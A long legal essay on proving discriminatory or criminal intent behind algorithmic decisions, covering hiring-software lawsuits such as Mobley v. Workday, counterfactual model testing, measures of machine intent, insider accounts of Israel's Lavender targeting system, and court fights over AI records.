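Confidence that a gap is real depends on the number of applicants as well as the size of the gap. Suppose a model selects 12 per cent of younger applicants and 9 per cent of older ones. With 100 people in each group, the difference is about 0.7 standard deviations, which chance could easily produce. With 10,000 in each group, the same difference is nearly seven standard deviations. In another 1977 case, about the selection of jurors, the Supreme Court suggested that a social scientist would doubt that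 chance explained a difference of more than two or three standard deviations. When software handles millions of applications, even a trivial gap will exceed that level. The calculation rules out chance, but it does not show whether the employer wanted the gap or never checked for it.

*McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987) is the main authority against inferring intent from statistics. Warren McCleskey, a Black man sentenced to death in Georgia for killing a white police officer, relied on a study of more than 2,000 murder cases. After allowing for 39 other factors, the researchers found that the odds of a death sentence were 4.3 times as high when the victim was white. The Supreme Court assumed the study was valid but ruled against him 5–4 because he had not proved that anyone in his own case acted with a discriminatory purpose.

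Part of the majority's reasoning in McCleskey v. Kemp applies poorly to a machine learning model. Georgia's sentencing figures came from many prosecutors and juries, each looking at different facts, and the state had no practical way to explain them all. A hiring model applies the same weights to every applicant, and the company that runs it can be required to explain it. A pattern in the model's output is therefore much better evidence about its next decision than Georgia's pattern was about McCleskey's jury. But the majority also wanted proof of a person's purpose, and a model can consistently apply a bias that nobody intended.

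### Why intent now matters more

Until recently, claimants who could prove an unequal effect, known as disparate impact, often did not have to argue about intent. This is still true in many private lawsuits, because Congress wrote disparate impact into the main employment discrimination statute in 1991 and a president cannot repeal it. But federal agencies have largely abandoned the theory. In April 2025 President Trump ordered them to stop using it as far as possible, an order that Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit* describes as part of a fractured legal landscape. The EEOC then moved to close pending complaints that rested only on disparate impact, and in December the Justice Department repealed its rules applying the theory to organisations it funds. These changes would not affect the iTutorGroup case, because the EEOC alleged intentional discrimination.

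Texas's AI statute, HB 149, took effect on 1 January 2026. It bars anyone from developing or deploying an AI system "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate against a protected class", and adds that "a disparate impact is not sufficient by itself to demonstrate an intent to discriminate". The words "by itself" allow the state to start from a disparate impact and add other evidence of intent, much as in *Arlington Heights*. A company that stops measuring its outcomes because it thinks they no longer count is misreading the statute.

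Only the state's attorney general can enforce HB 149. After receiving a complaint through an official website, the attorney general can issue a civil investigative demand, which compels a company to hand over information before any lawsuit. The demand can cover the system's purpose, the type of data used to train it, the measures used to evaluate it, its known limitations, and how the company monitors it. The attorney general can also ask for any other document reasonably necessary to the investigation. This last power probably matters most, because a company can meet several of the other requests with a "high-level description", and a company that built a hiring model to avoid older people is unlikely to say so there.

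The item on known limitations could be more useful. A company that answers "scores applicants over 50 lower than equally qualified younger ones" has put in writing that it knows about the disparity. If it leaves out a limitation that its engineers had reported, the omission would be hard to explain. The attorney general must give a company 60 days to correct a violation before suing, and a federally insured bank counts as complying with the discrimination section if it follows banking law. The section would therefore pose little risk to the bank in the earlier examples.

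English law takes nearly the opposite approach to deliberate and accidental bias. Under section 13 of the Equality Act 2010, an employer discriminates directly if it treats someone less favourably "because of" a protected characteristic, and the claimant need not prove intent to discriminate. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a council let people of state pension age swim free. Mr and Mrs James were both 61, but he had to pay 75p because men reached pension age at 65 and women at 60. The council had wanted to help pensioners, but the House of Lords held by three to two that it had discriminated, because Mr James would have swum free if he had been a woman.

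A counterfactual test can show whether a model used in England gives a man a worse result solely because its input says "male". If so, the test may come close to proving direct discrimination, whether or not anyone was aware of it. Age is a partial exception, since employers can try to justify even direct age discrimination as a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. When the model relies on something that merely correlates with sex, such as part-time work, the claim will usually be for indirect discrimination, which the employer can also try to justify.

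### Where *Mobley v. Workday* stands

The leading American case on hiring software shows how far a claimant can get with outcomes alone. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 through Workday, whose software many employers use to screen candidates, and got none of them. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later. He alleges that Workday's tools discriminate by race, age and disability. Workday denies this and says its customers make the hiring decisions.

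In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California separated the claims in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024) by whether they required proof of intent. She let the disparate-impact claims proceed and accepted that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers. She dismissed the intentional discrimination claims because Mobley had not alleged facts showing that Workday meant employers to use its tools in a discriminatory way. Mobley's overnight rejection suggests that software rejected him without any person reading his application, which supports a claim about the software but makes it harder to identify someone who decided against him because of his race.

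The case has since expanded through the claims that do not require proof of intent. Lin let Mobley represent other applicants aged 40 or over on the age claim. When Workday objected that this group could include "hundreds of millions" of people, she replied that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice", according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. In March 2026 she rejected Workday's argument that the federal age discrimination statute does not cover job applicants, HR Dive reported.

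Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026), in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, describe Judge Lin's ruling that June. She allowed claims under California's employment discrimination statute because the plaintiffs had alleged that Workday designs and runs its hiring tools from its California headquarters. One plaintiff may argue that the software picks up signs of illness, such as gaps for medical leave. Lin struck out another plaintiff's claim of bias against Asian Americans, which the plaintiffs had added without permission. In July, while the parties were exchanging evidence, she refused to let Workday appeal early on the age claim (Mealey's, *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit*, 2026).

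No court has found that Workday's software discriminates, and no claim of intentional discrimination is currently pending. The surviving claims could still matter for intent, because they entitle the plaintiffs to seek internal records. If those records include a message from someone who knew of a racial gap and welcomed it, the plaintiffs could ask to revive the intentional discrimination claim. A plaintiff who can sue only for intentional discrimination may lose before seeing any documents, which is the problem Bathaee worried about.

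### Can the old decision be run again?

Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2018), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, are more optimistic than Bathaee, arguing that discrimination can be easier to prove in algorithms than in human decisions, provided that companies keep the right records. A manager who turned down a 61-year-old may not know his own reasons, and nobody can make him forget the application and decide again. With an algorithm, an investigator can examine the outcome its builders chose to predict, the inputs they used and the training data, then change one of these and measure how much of the gap between groups disappears.

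The argument for testing a model is strong when its owner has frozen and stored it and its inputs are known. Obermeyer and colleagues did much of this testing on the hospital program, and traced its racial gap to the choice of cost as the label. The argument is weaker when the tester must decide what counts as changing only one thing.

Mobley's CV, for example, lists a 1995 degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college for men. A tester could change his date of birth and see no effect, because the model can still infer his age from the year of graduation. Changing that year too would make Mobley's career longer than his adult life. If the tester then shortens his work history, the score may fall because he has less experience, which an employer may lawfully consider. Comparing many real applicants with similar experience avoids these impossible histories, but somebody has to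 decide which differences in experience may legitimately affect the score. An employer using a proxy to hide its purpose would exploit this ambiguity.

Updates can make past decisions hard to test. The software that rejected Mobley in 2018 may no longer exist, and finding no discrimination in today's version would be weak evidence about the version used then. To repeat an old decision, a tester needs the same version of the model, the same threshold and the inputs as they were that day. An employer that rents a language model may be unable to supply the old version because the developer can withdraw it.

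Some systems also give different answers to the same question. Language models usually pick each word partly at random, so a tester who submits the same application twice may get two different results. Setting the randomness to zero would make the answers more stable, but that is not how the employer used the system. The tester should instead run each version many times. Suppose the model recommends the older candidate in 30 runs out of 100, and the same candidate with a later birth date in 45 out of 100. The gap is about 2.2 standard deviations, so it is probably real. With the same rates but only 20 runs each, the gap would be about one standard deviation, and the tester could conclude very little.

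Even with the larger test, an individual claimant would struggle to prove her case. The model rejects the older version 70 times and the younger one 55 times, so the birth date accounts for roughly 15 of every 70 rejections, or 21 per cent. A federal age claim requires proof that age more likely than not made the difference. The candidate can therefore show that the system disfavours older people and still be unable to show that it would probably have chosen her had she been younger. The presumption in *Teamsters* might help her if many claimants sue together. A log of the actual run would not settle the matter either, because it contains only the result for her real birth date.

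Kleinberg and colleagues' claim is therefore strongest when the model is compared, as it should be, with a human recruiter, whose decisions are at least as random and cannot be repeated. But the claim depends mostly on their condition about records, which companies have no general duty to meet.

### Intention inside the program

The tests so far establish what affects a system's decisions. Computer scientists have also tried to define when a program intends a result, which matters most for offences defined by purpose, such as spoofing.

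Ashton adapted the criminal law's categories for programs that learn their own behaviour. On his definition, a program directly intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, can detect the result, can foresee that its action might cause it, and aims at it. As in Duff's definition, the result need not be likely. To find the aim, Ashton suggests imagining that the action could not produce the result. If the program would then do something else, the result was its aim.

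He adapts oblique intent in the same way. Suppose a video service trains a program to keep people watching, and the program learns that upsetting them works. It intends their distress as a means if it has to upset them to keep them watching, and obliquely if the distress is an almost certain by-product, much as in *Woollin*.

Ashton applies the definitions to a trading program that cancels nearly all its orders. As in *Coscia*, the cancellations alone do not prove spoofing. An investigator with a realistic market simulator could hide the program's large orders from the other simulated traders and see whether it kept placing them. If it did, it was presumably placing them to have them filled. If it stopped, it must have been placing them for the reaction they provoked, as Park's testimony established about Coscia's orders. Removing the program's ability to cancel would be a poorer test, because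 an honest trader would also place fewer large orders if he could not withdraw them.

Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, turned the idea into a number, the intention quotient. Take a self-driving car that has hit a pedestrian. At each moment before the collision, the researchers calculate three probabilities of a crash: $P_{\max}$ if the car did everything it could to cause one, $P_{\min}$ if it did everything it could to avoid one, and $P$ for the way the car actually drives. The quotient is

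$$\rho = \frac{P - P_{\min}}{P_{\max} - P_{\min}}$$

The intention quotient is 1 for a car that drives as if trying to hit someone and 0 for one that drives as if trying not to. Its denominator, called the scope of agency, measures how much the car's choices mattered.

Suppose that on a dry stretch of road the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.7. The quotient is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75, and the scope is 0.8. A moment later the car reaches ice, where the probabilities are 0.35, 0.25 and 0.33. The quotient is now 0.8, but the scope is only 0.1, so the car could hardly have changed the outcome. The method averages the quotients, weighting each by its scope, which gives about 0.76. The average scope is 0.45.

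Cano Córdoba and colleagues find evidence of intentional behaviour above an upper threshold of 0.75 and evidence of its absence below a lower threshold of 0.25. They also require an average scope of at least 0.5. The invented car passes the upper threshold, but its average scope is too low for a conclusion. In such cases they generate similar scenarios, for instance with a drier road or a more cautious pedestrian, and add them to the average until the evidence is sufficient or they reach a limit.

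They tested this on a simulated car that hit a pedestrian on a slippery road, beside a parked truck that blocked the view. In the original scenario, the quotient was 0.73 and the scope only 0.18. Adding 20 variations raised the quotient to 0.84 and the scope to 0.50, enough to find evidence of intent. When they compared three cars in the same scenario, the first car's final quotient was 0.86, a reckless car that ignored pedestrians had 0.53, and a cautious car had 0.14. The reckless car stayed between the thresholds even after 100 scenarios.

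The ranking is correct, but the researchers had programmed the first car to hit the pedestrian if it got the chance, according to Cano Córdoba (2025) in *Towards Responsible AI*. A prosecutor would learn that faster from the code. The method would be more useful for a learned system with no such line of code, but it needs an accurate model of the surroundings and of the car's behaviour in them. The test world had only about 120,000 possible states. The result also depends on which alternatives the analyst allows. Cano Córdoba and colleagues excluded cars that stop when nobody is near, because including extremely timid drivers would distort the comparison.

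Cano Córdoba suggests adjusting the thresholds to the standard of proof, with a stricter one for criminal cases. This risks confusing the quotient, which measures how closely the car's driving resembles an attack, with the standard of proof, which concerns how sure a jury must be. A quotient of 0.76 does not mean the car is 76 per cent likely to have intended anything, and meeting a threshold of 0.95 would not be proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

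Another of Cano Córdoba's examples shows the quotient's limits most clearly. A car's camera misreads speed limit signs of 30 as 80, so the car speeds only in slow areas. Its quotient would suggest that it speeds there on purpose, although its internal workings would show that it was trying to obey the signs. Cano Córdoba accepts this result because other road users face the same danger either way. That may be fair for compensation, but in a criminal court, a person who honestly misread the sign would not have intended to break the speed limit.

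### What a person learns from the test

None of these tests can show what any person knew. A quotient of 0.86 and Ashton's definitions describe a car and a program, and the engineers may have been trying to build the safest car on the road. Ashton leaves open whether a company would be liable for its program's spoofing, and regards the finding mainly as a way to identify the harm and as possible evidence about the company. A test that an expert runs for trial in 2026 proves how a system behaves, but nobody at the company could have read the result in 2024.

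The company's own tests, like the benefits agency's signed table of error rates, can prove knowledge once somebody has read them. Suppose that in May the employer's analyst runs 1,000 applications through the model with two different birth dates and finds that the later date raises the interview rate from 9 to 12 per cent. The analyst emails the figures to the head of recruitment, who replies that they will keep the current version until the autumn. By the time she replies, she knows that the model marks people down for their age.

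What she does next also bears on purpose, as it did for the manager who approved the cost label. Leaving in a birth date that she could remove in an afternoon starts to look like a decision to treat older people worse. If the model relies on years of experience instead, *Feeney* would support her, but much less if a second test showed that the model predicts job performance equally well without that input.

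HB 149 gives companies some reason to run such tests, since it offers a defence to a defendant that discovers a violation through its own testing. A company can also learn of a violation from an outsider. If Pincus had sent iTutorGroup her two applications and the two replies, and a manager had read them and left the software unchanged, her test would have been evidence of the manager's state of mind as well as of the rule.

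## Insider testimony about military targeting systems

Pincus could test iTutorGroup's software by sending it a second application, but nobody outside the Israeli military can test Lavender that way. Insiders say the system rates people in Gaza by how likely they are to be militants. The army keeps the scores, settings and review logs secret, so the public evidence is mostly what soldiers have told journalists and the army's replies.

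### What the officers described

The war in Gaza began after a Hamas-led attack on 7 October 2023 killed around 1,200 people in Israel. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation published that April by the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported the accounts of six anonymous intelligence officers who said they had used AI to generate targets.

According to the officers, Lavender learned the characteristics of known members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It then gave almost everyone in Gaza a rating from 1 to 100, and people who scored above a threshold became potential targets. At its peak it marked about 37,000 people, most of them supposedly junior.

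In earlier wars, the army planned to kill only senior commanders at home, and officers cross-checked the evidence on each one. The officers said the army now extended these strikes to every member of Hamas's armed wing, far too many people to check by hand. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked several hundred of Lavender's targets and found it 90 per cent accurate. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the raw intelligence. A senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, checking only that the target was a man, because the armed wings have no women.

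Another program, "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a marked man entered his family home. Two sources said that in the first weeks the army permitted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative.

The 10 per cent error rate may understate how often the system marked people whom the army could not lawfully attack. Staff checked the sample for "affiliation with Hamas", which is broader than membership of its armed wing. A source who had worked with the data science team said the team used "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. He worried that the system would therefore mark other people who communicated like civilians. Checking the sample also could not detect later mistakes, such as tracking a phone that a militant had given to his brother.

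B. said that officers also lowered the score threshold for attacks on days when they did not have enough targets. Suppose a system marks 10,000 people as militants, 90 per cent of them correctly, and a lower threshold adds another 10,000, of whom only half are militants. The share of correct marks falls to 70 per cent, and anyone still relying on the original check overestimates the system's accuracy by 20 percentage points.

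Some of the sources defended the system. B. trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Another officer said that checking junior militants was not worth the manpower, so one had to accept the margin of error and "live with it". His defense comes close to describing recklessness, although it proves only what he thought the policy was.

### The military's answer

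The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected this account in a written reply to the Guardian, which had also published the officers' claims. It said it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It described Lavender as simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said it does not contain a list of confirmed operatives whom soldiers may attack. It added that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law.

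The IDF also denied using fixed civilian allowances. It said its procedures require it to assess the military advantage and expected civilian harm for each target individually, and that it does not strike when the harm would be excessive. It defended unguided bombs as standard weapons in developed militaries, said most of its munitions were precision-guided, and rejected the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. It also said that Hamas places fighters and weapons among civilians, and that the IDF investigates exceptional incidents.

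Much of this is compatible with what the officers said, because a directive can require an independent examination and an officer can still complete it in 20 seconds. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) points out that the military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

The army's denial that it predicts who is a militant is harder to reconcile with a 2023 lecture by "Col. Yoav", the head of a military AI centre. According to Abraham, who obtained footage, he described a system that found "dangerous people" by their resemblance to known militants. He said, "We rank the results and determine the threshold," and added that people make the final decisions. The lecture is good evidence that the army had such a tool, but it doesn't show how officers used it after October 2023, because he was speaking before the war about a system first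 used in 2021.

### What has come out since

In December 2024 the New York Times reported that, on the first day of the war, the military had issued an order authorising mid-ranking officers to risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike. This is the best support for the officers' account of civilian allowances. The military acknowledged changing its rules of engagement but said it had continued to obey the law. The full order and a sample of approvals might show whether 20 was a ceiling, with officers still required to weigh each strike, or an advance allowance that let them approve any strike within it, as Abraham's sources described.

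In 2025 Local Call, +972 and the Guardian reported that an Israeli intelligence database listed about 8,900 named militants as dead or probably dead, at a time when Gaza's health ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths. They concluded that 83 per cent of the dead were civilians. The military said the figures were incorrect. The comparison counts as civilians any militants the army had not named, and it does not measure Lavender's errors, since most civilians killed in a strike on a house were never the target. But someone in the military could have made the same comparison, and a record of that would show what commanders knew about the results.

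That documentary, *NAZA*, premiered in September 2026 and takes its title from the army's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. In +972 Magazine's *‘NAZA’* (2026), the directors, Yuval Abraham and Rachel Szor, say they interviewed 24 soldiers over three years and concluded that the mass killing of civilians was intentional. One officer said he had listened to families going about their lives in hundreds of homes and then approved the homes for bombing. Asked why, he replied, "You understand that the objective is to destroy."

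This is direct evidence of what that officer knew, but weaker evidence of his superiors' purpose unless he can say who told him the objective, and when. The film does not independently confirm the 2024 investigation, because Abraham worked on both and had already published some of the soldiers' testimony as news reports. The soldiers are anonymous because they feared retaliation, so outsiders cannot tell how many separate witnesses there are.

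The military initially said that one interviewee's service and role could not be independently verified, as Ynet's *IDF rejects NAZA claim it approved Gaza strike risking 500 civilian deaths* (2026) reported. Swan (2026), in *Naza controversy*, reported that it was considering legal action against the filmmakers. On 1 October it published a longer rebuttal, which Ben Kimon (2026), in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*, sets out. The military said that:

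- it had never planned, approved or carried out a strike expected to kill anything close to 500 civilians
- AI had never independently selected targets, and commanders decided whether to strike
- binding directives had never given automatic authorisation for strikes that put a fixed number of civilians at risk, such as 20 for a junior operative
- Lavender helps analysts and is not a database of approved targets
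- it assesses the aftermath of strikes and had reviewed hundreds of incidents.

It also said that many of the film's errors arose because the interviewees usually described only the early intelligence stages of a longer process. This is a fair objection to some of the testimony, since an intelligence officer can say how long he spent on a target and what he heard on a hacked phone but may not know whether a commander later weighed the strike again. However, it does little to rebut his account of his own review. The denial about fixed civilian allowances also concerns only what binding directives authorised, not what the officers said people did.

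### What a tribunal would have to prove

The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians who are not taking part in the fighting. Under Article 30, a person commits a crime only with "intent and knowledge", unless the statute provides otherwise. A person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. They know a circumstance if they are aware that it exists, for example that the man in a house is a civilian.

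ICC judges at first disagreed about whether accepting a risk was enough to prove intent. In 2007, in the case of Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader accused of recruiting child soldiers, pre-trial judges held that it could be. In a lecture for CILRAP, a legal research centre, Sara Porro quotes their description of a suspect who is aware of the risk and "accepts such an outcome", which is dolus eventualis. Other pre-trial judges rejected that reading in the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician whose troops had killed, raped and looted in the Central African Republic. They required near certainty in their *Decision Pursuant to Article 61(7)(a) and (b) of the Rome Statute* (2009). The judges at Lubanga's trial also excluded dolus eventualis in 2012, and in 2014 the appeal judges described the standard as virtual certainty, much like the test in *Woollin*.

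The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) set a lower standard. Stanislav Galić commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo while they shelled and sniped at its residents. According to the ICTY, his trial judges held in 2003 that someone who recklessly attacks civilians acts "wilfully", as the crime required, but that negligence is not enough. The appeal judges later confirmed this in a passage that Case Matrix Network reproduces. The prosecution also had to show that the attacker was aware that the victims were civilians or, if their status was in doubt, that a reasonable person could not have believed the target was a combatant.

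A commander who approves 1,000 strikes on people a system has marked, after reading that one mark in ten is wrong, can expect about 100 of those strikes to target people who are not militants, and some almost certainly will. He has what Simons calls statistical knowledge, but for any one strike he thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the target is a militant. Article 30 would probably protect him, because thinking there is a 10 per cent chance that a man is a civilian is far from being aware that he is one. A prosecutor could try to treat all 1,000 strikes as a single attack, but the court would then have to explain why a large, careful army should not be convicted on the same reasoning.

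He might also be acquitted under *Galić*. He knowingly took a risk, but if the 90 per cent figure was sound, a reasonable person could have believed each target was a combatant. His defence is weaker if he could easily have ordered a better check and chose not to.

Suppose he lowers the threshold, knowing that only half of the newly marked people are militants. A reasonable person could not believe that a particular one of them was a combatant on even odds, so the *Galić* test would probably support a conviction. Under Article 30 he would probably be acquitted, because he knew only that each person was as likely to be a civilian as a militant, unless the prosecution had other evidence that he wanted to hit civilians. The two tests would give different results until he knew that nearly everyone on the list was a civilian.

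#### The people in the house

The officers' accounts suggest that many of the dead were relatives and neighbours of men the army meant to kill, rather than people mistaken for targets. The Rome Statute makes it a separate crime to launch an attack knowing that it will cause civilian harm "clearly excessive" in relation to the expected military advantage. This crime applies to international armed conflicts, the category ICC judges used when they issued arrest warrants over Gaza.

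Knowledge is easier to prove here because an estimate of the civilians likely to die is a written forecast for one strike, unlike an error rate, which covers thousands. A commander who reads that ten civilians are at home and approves the bombing can hardly claim that their deaths surprised him. The dispute is then over whether ten deaths were clearly excessive. The court's elements of this crime require the commander himself to have made that judgement, so one who honestly thought the attack proportionate may have a defence.

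The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary* reasonably argues that estimating collateral damage is not by itself evidence of targeting civilians, since commanders need the estimate to decide whether a strike is lawful. The article also notes that Abraham's own source described bombing as subject to a check on collateral damage. But what a commander does with the estimate can still be evidence. If officers routinely approved strikes expected to kill 15 civilians for a man of little military importance, a prosecutor could argue that nobody was weighing civilian harm against military advantage. The judges in *Galić* accepted that some apparently disproportionate attacks may support an inference that civilians were the real target.

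### Does command responsibility fill the gap?

Marta Bo, an international criminal lawyer, examined the gap in the *Journal of International Criminal Justice* in 2021. People who use autonomous weapons often risk civilian lives without aiming at civilians, so whether the ICC could convict them depends on whether the crime of attacking civilians covers risk-taking. The crime largely doesn't cover it under the *Bemba* reading.

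Some military lawyers consider the existing rules adequate. Michael Schmitt argued in 2013 that a superior would be accountable if he knew, or should have known, that a subordinate had programmed an autonomous weapon to commit war crimes and did nothing. Article 28 of the Rome Statute makes military commanders responsible for crimes by forces under their control if they knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps. "Should have known" is close to negligence, so it is far easier to prove than near certainty.

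The *Bemba* case shows the attraction of prosecuting someone as a commander. In March 2009 the judges adjourned the hearing and asked the prosecutor to consider amending the charges, according to the ICC's *Pre-Trial Chamber II commits Jean-Pierre Bemba Gombo to trial*. In June they found too little evidence that Bemba knew his troops would commit the alleged crimes when he sent them, but committed him to trial as their commander. A commentary on International Justice Monitor criticised the judges for interpreting "should have known" with the help of a Yugoslavia tribunal ruling that had already been overturned on appeal. Bemba was convicted in 2016, but the appeal judges acquitted him two years later, partly because the trial judges had wrongly assessed the measures he took to control troops in another country.

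A more basic problem with applying Article 28 to Lavender is that the article makes commanders responsible only for crimes their forces committed, and a program cannot commit a crime. If an officer approves a strike after 20 seconds, sincerely believing that the target is a militant, he may lack the intent that Article 30 requires, in which case there is no crime for his commander to have prevented.

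Command responsibility is easier to establish when a subordinate knew more, for example when an officer recognises a man marked as a target as a civil defence worker and approves the strike anyway, and his commander hears of it and lets him carry on. One of Abraham's sources said that he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of strikes had fallen, and that senior officers did not make such decisions. This testimony would help a general who denied knowing about the additions, but it would also be evidence that he had failed to supervise.

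The duty to take precautions is broader. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that their targets are not civilians, and must treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), Taylor Kate Woodcock, a law researcher, and Rainer Rehak, a computer scientist, argue that Lavender's use systematically violates the law of war. Rehak says that the system learned from a few confirmed militants and many unlabelled people. Such data include no confirmed civilians, who are needed to measure false positives, so the hand-checked sample matters even more. But their account of the system relies largely on the journalists' reporting. Breaching the duty to take precautions can make a state responsible without proof of a guilty mind, but it does not by itself make a commander a war criminal.

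Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues for looking at all the strikes together, because reviewing them one at a time reveals almost nothing when a system produces thousands of targets. He cites a newspaper account in which the prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told the army chief, "I don't care about targets," and demanded that he bring down buildings. If accurate, that would be better evidence of purpose than anything in Lavender's settings, though the prosecution would have to connect it to the orders that followed. Israel says it has gone to great lengths to avoid civilian casualties (Balmer, 2026, *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film*).

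A pattern of strikes is persuasive only if each strike is well documented. When the ICC's pre-trial judges issued warrants for Netanyahu and his former defence minister, Yoav Gallant, in November 2024, they found reasonable grounds to believe that both men were criminally responsible, as civilian superiors, for attacks on civilians. But they said the prosecution's material allowed findings on only two such incidents. Israel rejects the accusations and disputes the court's jurisdiction.

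### The records that would decide it

A tribunal could resolve much of the disagreement between the officers and the military using records that a system like Lavender would normally produce. The validation sample would show whom the staff checked, at what threshold, and whether they were looking for fighters or anyone connected with Hamas. If the sample contained 300 people, a 90 per cent accuracy result would have a margin of error of about three points. The distribution list would show which commanders read the result.

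A record of changes to the threshold would test B.'s account. If the threshold fell on days when the army was short of targets, and messages from those days demanded more, his account would be hard to dismiss. If it never changed, he was wrong about something important. Timestamps showing that most officers closed a case within half a minute would contradict the military's claim that officers examined targets independently, while a typical time of an hour would support it. Since another officer may have examined the same target later, the tribunal would need the times for the whole process.

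The approval file is the most important evidence on the deaths of relatives and neighbours, because it should contain the civilian estimate, the commander's reasons and any alternative he rejected. The aftermath reviews that the IDF cites as evidence of care could also help the prosecution. If a commander read in November that officers had repeatedly bombed the wrong men because phones had changed hands, he could not claim in December that he was unaware of the problem.

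International rules do little to make armies keep these records. States discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva adopted 11 guiding principles in 2019. Under these principles, humans must remain responsible and systems should operate within a responsible chain of command, but no one is required to keep logs. The talks also focus on weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. Lavender, as Woodcock says, is not an attack system and belongs to an earlier stage, so a treaty limited to such weapons might not cover it. A non-binding declaration that the United States launched in 2023 calls for documentation of military AI, but only in a form that a state's own defence personnel can audit.

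## Getting the records into court

An army can usually keep its records from outsiders, but anyone who sues a company in the United States can demand documents, logs and testimony through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant evidence. Many claimants never reach that stage, and some who do are told that the record they need doesn't exist.

### How much access seems to matter

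Stewart coded 168 disputes over algorithmic decisions, from 2012 to 2025, by how much evidence the claimants had obtained. Among the disputes that had ended, claimants with some access to evidence succeeded in 101 of 109, and those with none succeeded in 1 of 11. In that one case, California officials reversed a mass lockout of benefit claimants after a public outcry and pressure from legislators.

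The coding, which a single researcher did, makes the gap less impressive. Success includes any settlement of $50,000 or more, so iTutorGroup's counts even though the company admitted nothing. Full access means the claimant had the inputs, the outputs, and either the system's logic or comparable cases. Partial access is much looser. In borderline cases, Stewart coded access as partial if the claimant could make a specific, testable claim, such as that a system penalises applicants over 50, and as none if the claim stayed general. This rule can count a claimant with a strong case as having access even if they received no documents, which makes the link between access and success partly circular.

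Stewart concedes that selection probably explains much of the pattern. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, claimants drop cases when the records reveal nothing wrong, and judges may grant discovery more readily when a claim already looks good. Of the 28 cases without access, 17 were still open. The paper's tables give the number that had ended as 11 in one place and 13 in another. The gap is large on either count, but it doesn't show how much seeing the records would improve a claimant's chances.

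Stewart codes six failed cases against online platforms as having full access and attributes the failures to Section 230 immunity. That coding is hard to accept because courts dismissed all six on the pleadings, before any discovery. In one of them, *Taamneh*, the Supreme Court assumed that the relatives' allegations were true and decided the case on the law of aiding and abetting, not Section 230. The six cases are better evidence that a claimant can lose before obtaining any records.

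Claims about intent are particularly at risk of being dismissed before discovery. Federal rules let a plaintiff allege a state of mind in general terms, but the facts alleged must still make it plausible, and Mobley's claim of intentional discrimination was dismissed because it did not meet that requirement. Securities fraud claims face a stricter standard. A 1995 statute requires investors to allege facts that give rise to a "strong inference" of scienter, and normally pauses discovery until the judge rules on whether the complaint is sufficient. The investors in Bathaee's trading example would have to describe the developer's state of mind before reading any of his messages, so they would need an insider, a regulator's findings or a very suspicious trading pattern.

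Stewart proposes letting people who are refused a job or a loan ask, within 30 days, to run up to 50 altered versions of their case through the model that rejected them. If the organisation had not kept that model, the presumption would favour the applicant. This would give many people the kind of evidence that Pincus got by applying twice, but it would not show why anyone built the model that way.

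### The fight over ChatGPT's logs

A party must preserve relevant records from the moment it can reasonably foresee a lawsuit, which may mean switching off routine deletion. The New York Times and other publishers tested how far that duty goes when they sued OpenAI for copyright infringement. They alleged that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on their articles and that the chatbot sometimes reproduced them. OpenAI claims fair use.

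On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Wang (2025) ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data" that it would otherwise have deleted, in *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*. The order applied even where a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it. A few days later she refused to reconsider, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025). OpenAI's lawyers objected in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025) that the order forced the company to break its commitment to let users decide what happens to their conversations. In October the two sides agreed to end the ongoing duty to preserve logs, with some exceptions, in a *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025).

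By then OpenAI and the publishers were also fighting over what OpenAI had to hand over. Wang ordered it to produce a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI had offered instead to search for conversations that involved the publishers' work. In its *Memorandum of Law* (2025), OpenAI said the publishers conceded that more than 99.99 per cent of the sample had nothing to do with their claim that ChatGPT's outputs infringed their content, which would leave fewer than 2,000 relevant conversations.

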